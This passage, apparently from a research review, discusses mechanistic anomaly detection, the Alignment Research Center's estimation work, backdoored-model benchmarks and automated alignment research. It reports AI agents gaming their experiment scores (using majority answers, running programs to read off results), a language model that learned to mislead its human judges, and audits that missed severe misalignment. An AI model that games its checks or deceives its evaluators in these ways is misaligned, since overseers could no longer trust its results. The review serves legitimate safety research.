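In 2025 the Center set a goal of matching random sampling in estimating a network's average output. *Competing with sampling* explains that the Center had previously worked on such estimates with "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". The new goal lets researchers compare an algorithm with sampling, either by running both or by proving which is more accurate. It is also directly useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

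Winer illustrates this kind of estimate with a problem about prime factors, which also works on a small scale. What share of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats? (The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has none, which counts as even.) Suppose someone may check only ten of the numbers, chosen at random, and finds that six have an even number. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other 90 are similar and gives an estimate of 60%. Someone who instead presumes that the unchecked numbers split equally between even and odd would estimate

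(6 + 45) / 100 = 51%.

The right answer is 49%. Over many random choices of ten numbers, sampling is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and the equal split by less than 2.

Winer acknowledges that an estimator based on such a presumption could perform terribly if the presumption were false. But anyone can check the estimate by counting all 100 numbers or, for a small random network, by running the network on a very large number of inputs. There is no comparable way to measure how close a proposed definition of "the normal reason" is to the right one.

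The history of one algorithm suggests that trying to outperform sampling made a difference. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center published the general method behind its later results on random networks. According to the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method needed new details to make the errors small, and its researchers found them only because they had begun trying to outperform sampling. In 2025 they also solved some smaller problems of the same kind, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true when its variables are set at random.

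A visiting physicist who spent two weeks at the Alignment Research Center in 2025 also noticed the change. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes the older ideas about latent knowledge as making philosophical sense but being hard to turn into experiments. The physicist found the newer problems "astonishingly concrete", with researchers arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics.

The change points to a weakness in relying only on counterexamples. A counterexample can show where a scheme fails, but if the next version also fails, it is hard to tell whether the builder has made progress. If a measured error falls by half, the builder can see that the revision helped, even if the algorithm is still not good enough. Builders must also propose something definite before anyone can look for a counterexample, and for MAD they had run out of definite proposals.

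A defender of the worst-case standard could reply that the Center has kept the standard and changed only how it measures progress. The matching sampling principle covers every setting of a network's weights, and its rule against trusting unexamined behaviour comes from the worry about deceptive models. The early counterexamples may have helped the Center choose its current work by showing how much depended on a usable definition of an explanation. But they did not provide that definition, and the Center made faster progress once it had something to measure.

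The new goal has some of the same difficulties as benchmarks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in total prizes. AIcrowd, the contest's host, says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks. Anyone can score an entry accurately, but a high score on random networks may be weak evidence of how well a method would work on trained ones. The Center had previously tested its estimators on small language models, and Hilton describes moving from these to simpler random networks. The theorists therefore got better feedback partly by studying systems less like the ones they worry about.

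### Rising scores and uneven transfer

Empirical researchers could compare scores from the start, and on some tests the scores have risen substantially. On backdoored image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution clearly outperformed the best existing defence. Progress across the whole field is harder to trace because researchers often evaluate new detectors on new tests. Keenan and colleagues, for example, have not reported how functional attribution performs on the Llama tasks where EleutherAI's detectors failed.

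Johnston and colleagues call their experiments exploratory and point out that the tasks and triggers were simple. They conclude that simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, but question how reliable they would be in realistic settings. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on anything other than backdoors as preliminary.

Few tests use anomalies that nobody planted, although Christiano asked for such tests in 2022. Researchers have tried detectors on adversarial images, unfamiliar inputs and a language model that learned to mislead the people judging it. The misleading model is the closest to the failure that alignment researchers worry about, and it was the one where a detector did little better than guessing.

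Other safety measurements have also missed failures that researchers had not planted. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Although those audits were not anomaly detectors, they also had to test for behaviour that testers had not anticipated. Iteration improved the tests, but only after real incidents had exposed the problem. Anthropic has since added evaluations aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside its permitted targets.

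By 2026, both EleutherAI and the Alignment Research Center had made MAD a lower priority. EleutherAI did so after testing its detectors on Llama, and it could identify the tasks they had failed on and largely explain why. The Center had no detector to test, so it could not measure how far its proposals were from working.

### What each kind of feedback can miss

A breaker can reject a proposal quickly but may make the same mistake as the builder. A benchmark score does not depend on anyone's intuition, though it may measure the wrong thing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) offers a way to compare these risks by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy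 to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong about them.

Both ways of working combine tasks that have definite answers with tasks that need judgement. When researchers measure performance, they can calculate a detector's AUROC, but they have to judge whether a planted backdoor resembles real deception. Worst-case work can involve checking a proof that no efficient defender can recognise a trigger, and then judging whether training could produce the network in the proof. The builder–breaker method is unusual in relying on judgement at almost every step, because the players must keep asking whether a failure story is plausible.

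Bowkis and colleagues worry particularly about mistakes that several pieces of evidence share. In their example, ten papers each suggest that a new AI system is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it may be much higher if they all rely on the same false assumption.

The same problem can make a search for counterexamples look more thorough than it is. Suppose that 12 breakers examine a flawed detector, and each independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that they all miss it is

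0.7¹² ≈ 1.4%.

Now suppose that finding 10% of flaws requires an idea that none of the breakers has had. The chance that they all miss a given flaw rises to about 11%, and adding more breakers with the same background cannot reduce it below 10%. Benchmarks have a similar limit, because a detector that succeeds on ten sets of planted backdoors may rely on a feature that all ten share because of how people plant backdoors.

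The two groups also find out about their mistakes differently. When EleutherAI overestimated its detectors, a second model exposed the error. If a breaker wrongly rejects a good scheme, probably nobody will build it, so the mistake can go unnoticed. This makes it impossible to count how many useful detectors the worst-case standard has cost the field. (It has not led anyone to deploy a bad one either, since no proposal has passed.)

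Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration usually corrects mistakes in science. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers lack a safe way to iterate, because a false assurance could lead someone to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the error. This is a strong objection to relying on measured scores where one miss could be catastrophic, but it applies equally to relying on a mistaken belief that no counterexample exists.

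### What automated researchers can improve

Recent experiments with AI systems as alignment researchers show what iteration can achieve when a computer can score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that searched for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after another five days and cost about $18,000.

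The gain did not transfer evenly. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. The method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea, and in a simple way, but it also concluded that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given.

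Some agents raised their scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the experiment. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to make a model predict whether programs were correct, but it ran the programs on some tests and read off the answers instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have credited the agents with better teaching methods.

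In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to make such gains harder to fake. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, an agent had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. A separate benchmark that the agents did not know about tested whether the improvement generalized.

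The agents' top-ranked methods improved all ten models on the hidden benchmarks, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average across several runs. Methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also warn that each automated result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 detectors all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and their scores had independent random errors of about 0.02, the best would score about 0.85.

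Researchers could use a similar system to improve anomaly detectors, since they can already compute AUROC automatically on backdoored and quirky models. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement, which is a reason to use several. They combined scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method makes no progress on any one benchmark. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 1 on two tasks and 0.5, equivalent to guessing, on a third. If each task is scored by the share of the gap between guessing and perfect detection that the detector closes, its scores are 1, 1 and 0. Their ordinary average is 0.67, but their geometric mean is 0. Using the geometric mean would give researchers a strong incentive to fix the kind of uneven performance that EleutherAI found.

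But more attempts may not produce a new kind of detector. In the work on flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following one published technique. Agents working on anomaly detection might similarly produce hundreds of variations on the Mahalanobis distance. Chen and colleagues got agents to propose more novel methods by rejecting familiar ones. In two trials this matched or improved the benchmark scores, but one of the new methods did worse in a broader audit.

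Their study also shows what a score can miss. They rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, including instruction following. Every reported method passed this check, yet all ten models scored lower on instruction following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test was too small to distinguish drops of this size from chance. Chen and colleagues point out that passing the check rules out a collapse but does not show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

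The most important limitation for anomaly detection is that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and these are the failures MAD is supposed to catch. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike the ten tasks they chose. Empirical researchers have made part of this task measurable by planting anomalies. Automation could greatly improve their scores on planted anomalies, but it would not tell them how well those scores predict performance on anomalies that nobody planted.

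Theorists could also benefit from automation, especially now that the Alignment Research Center has a goal toward which a computer can score progress. An agent can propose a better estimator, and researchers can compare the estimator's errors with those of sampling. Agents may also find proofs, although Bowkis and colleagues note that current models sometimes produce convincing proofs of false claims. Both tasks are crisp, meaning that reviewers can eventually establish who is right.

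An automated builder–breaker game would be harder to supervise if the agents only told failure stories. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to produce research that reviewers approve of will leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Such an agent might learn to tell plausible-sounding failure stories, or to give persuasive reasons why the detector has no failures. Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by asking the breaker for a real network that evades the detector, since they could run it and check. But if the breaker found none, they would still have to judge whether the detector was good or the search was poor.
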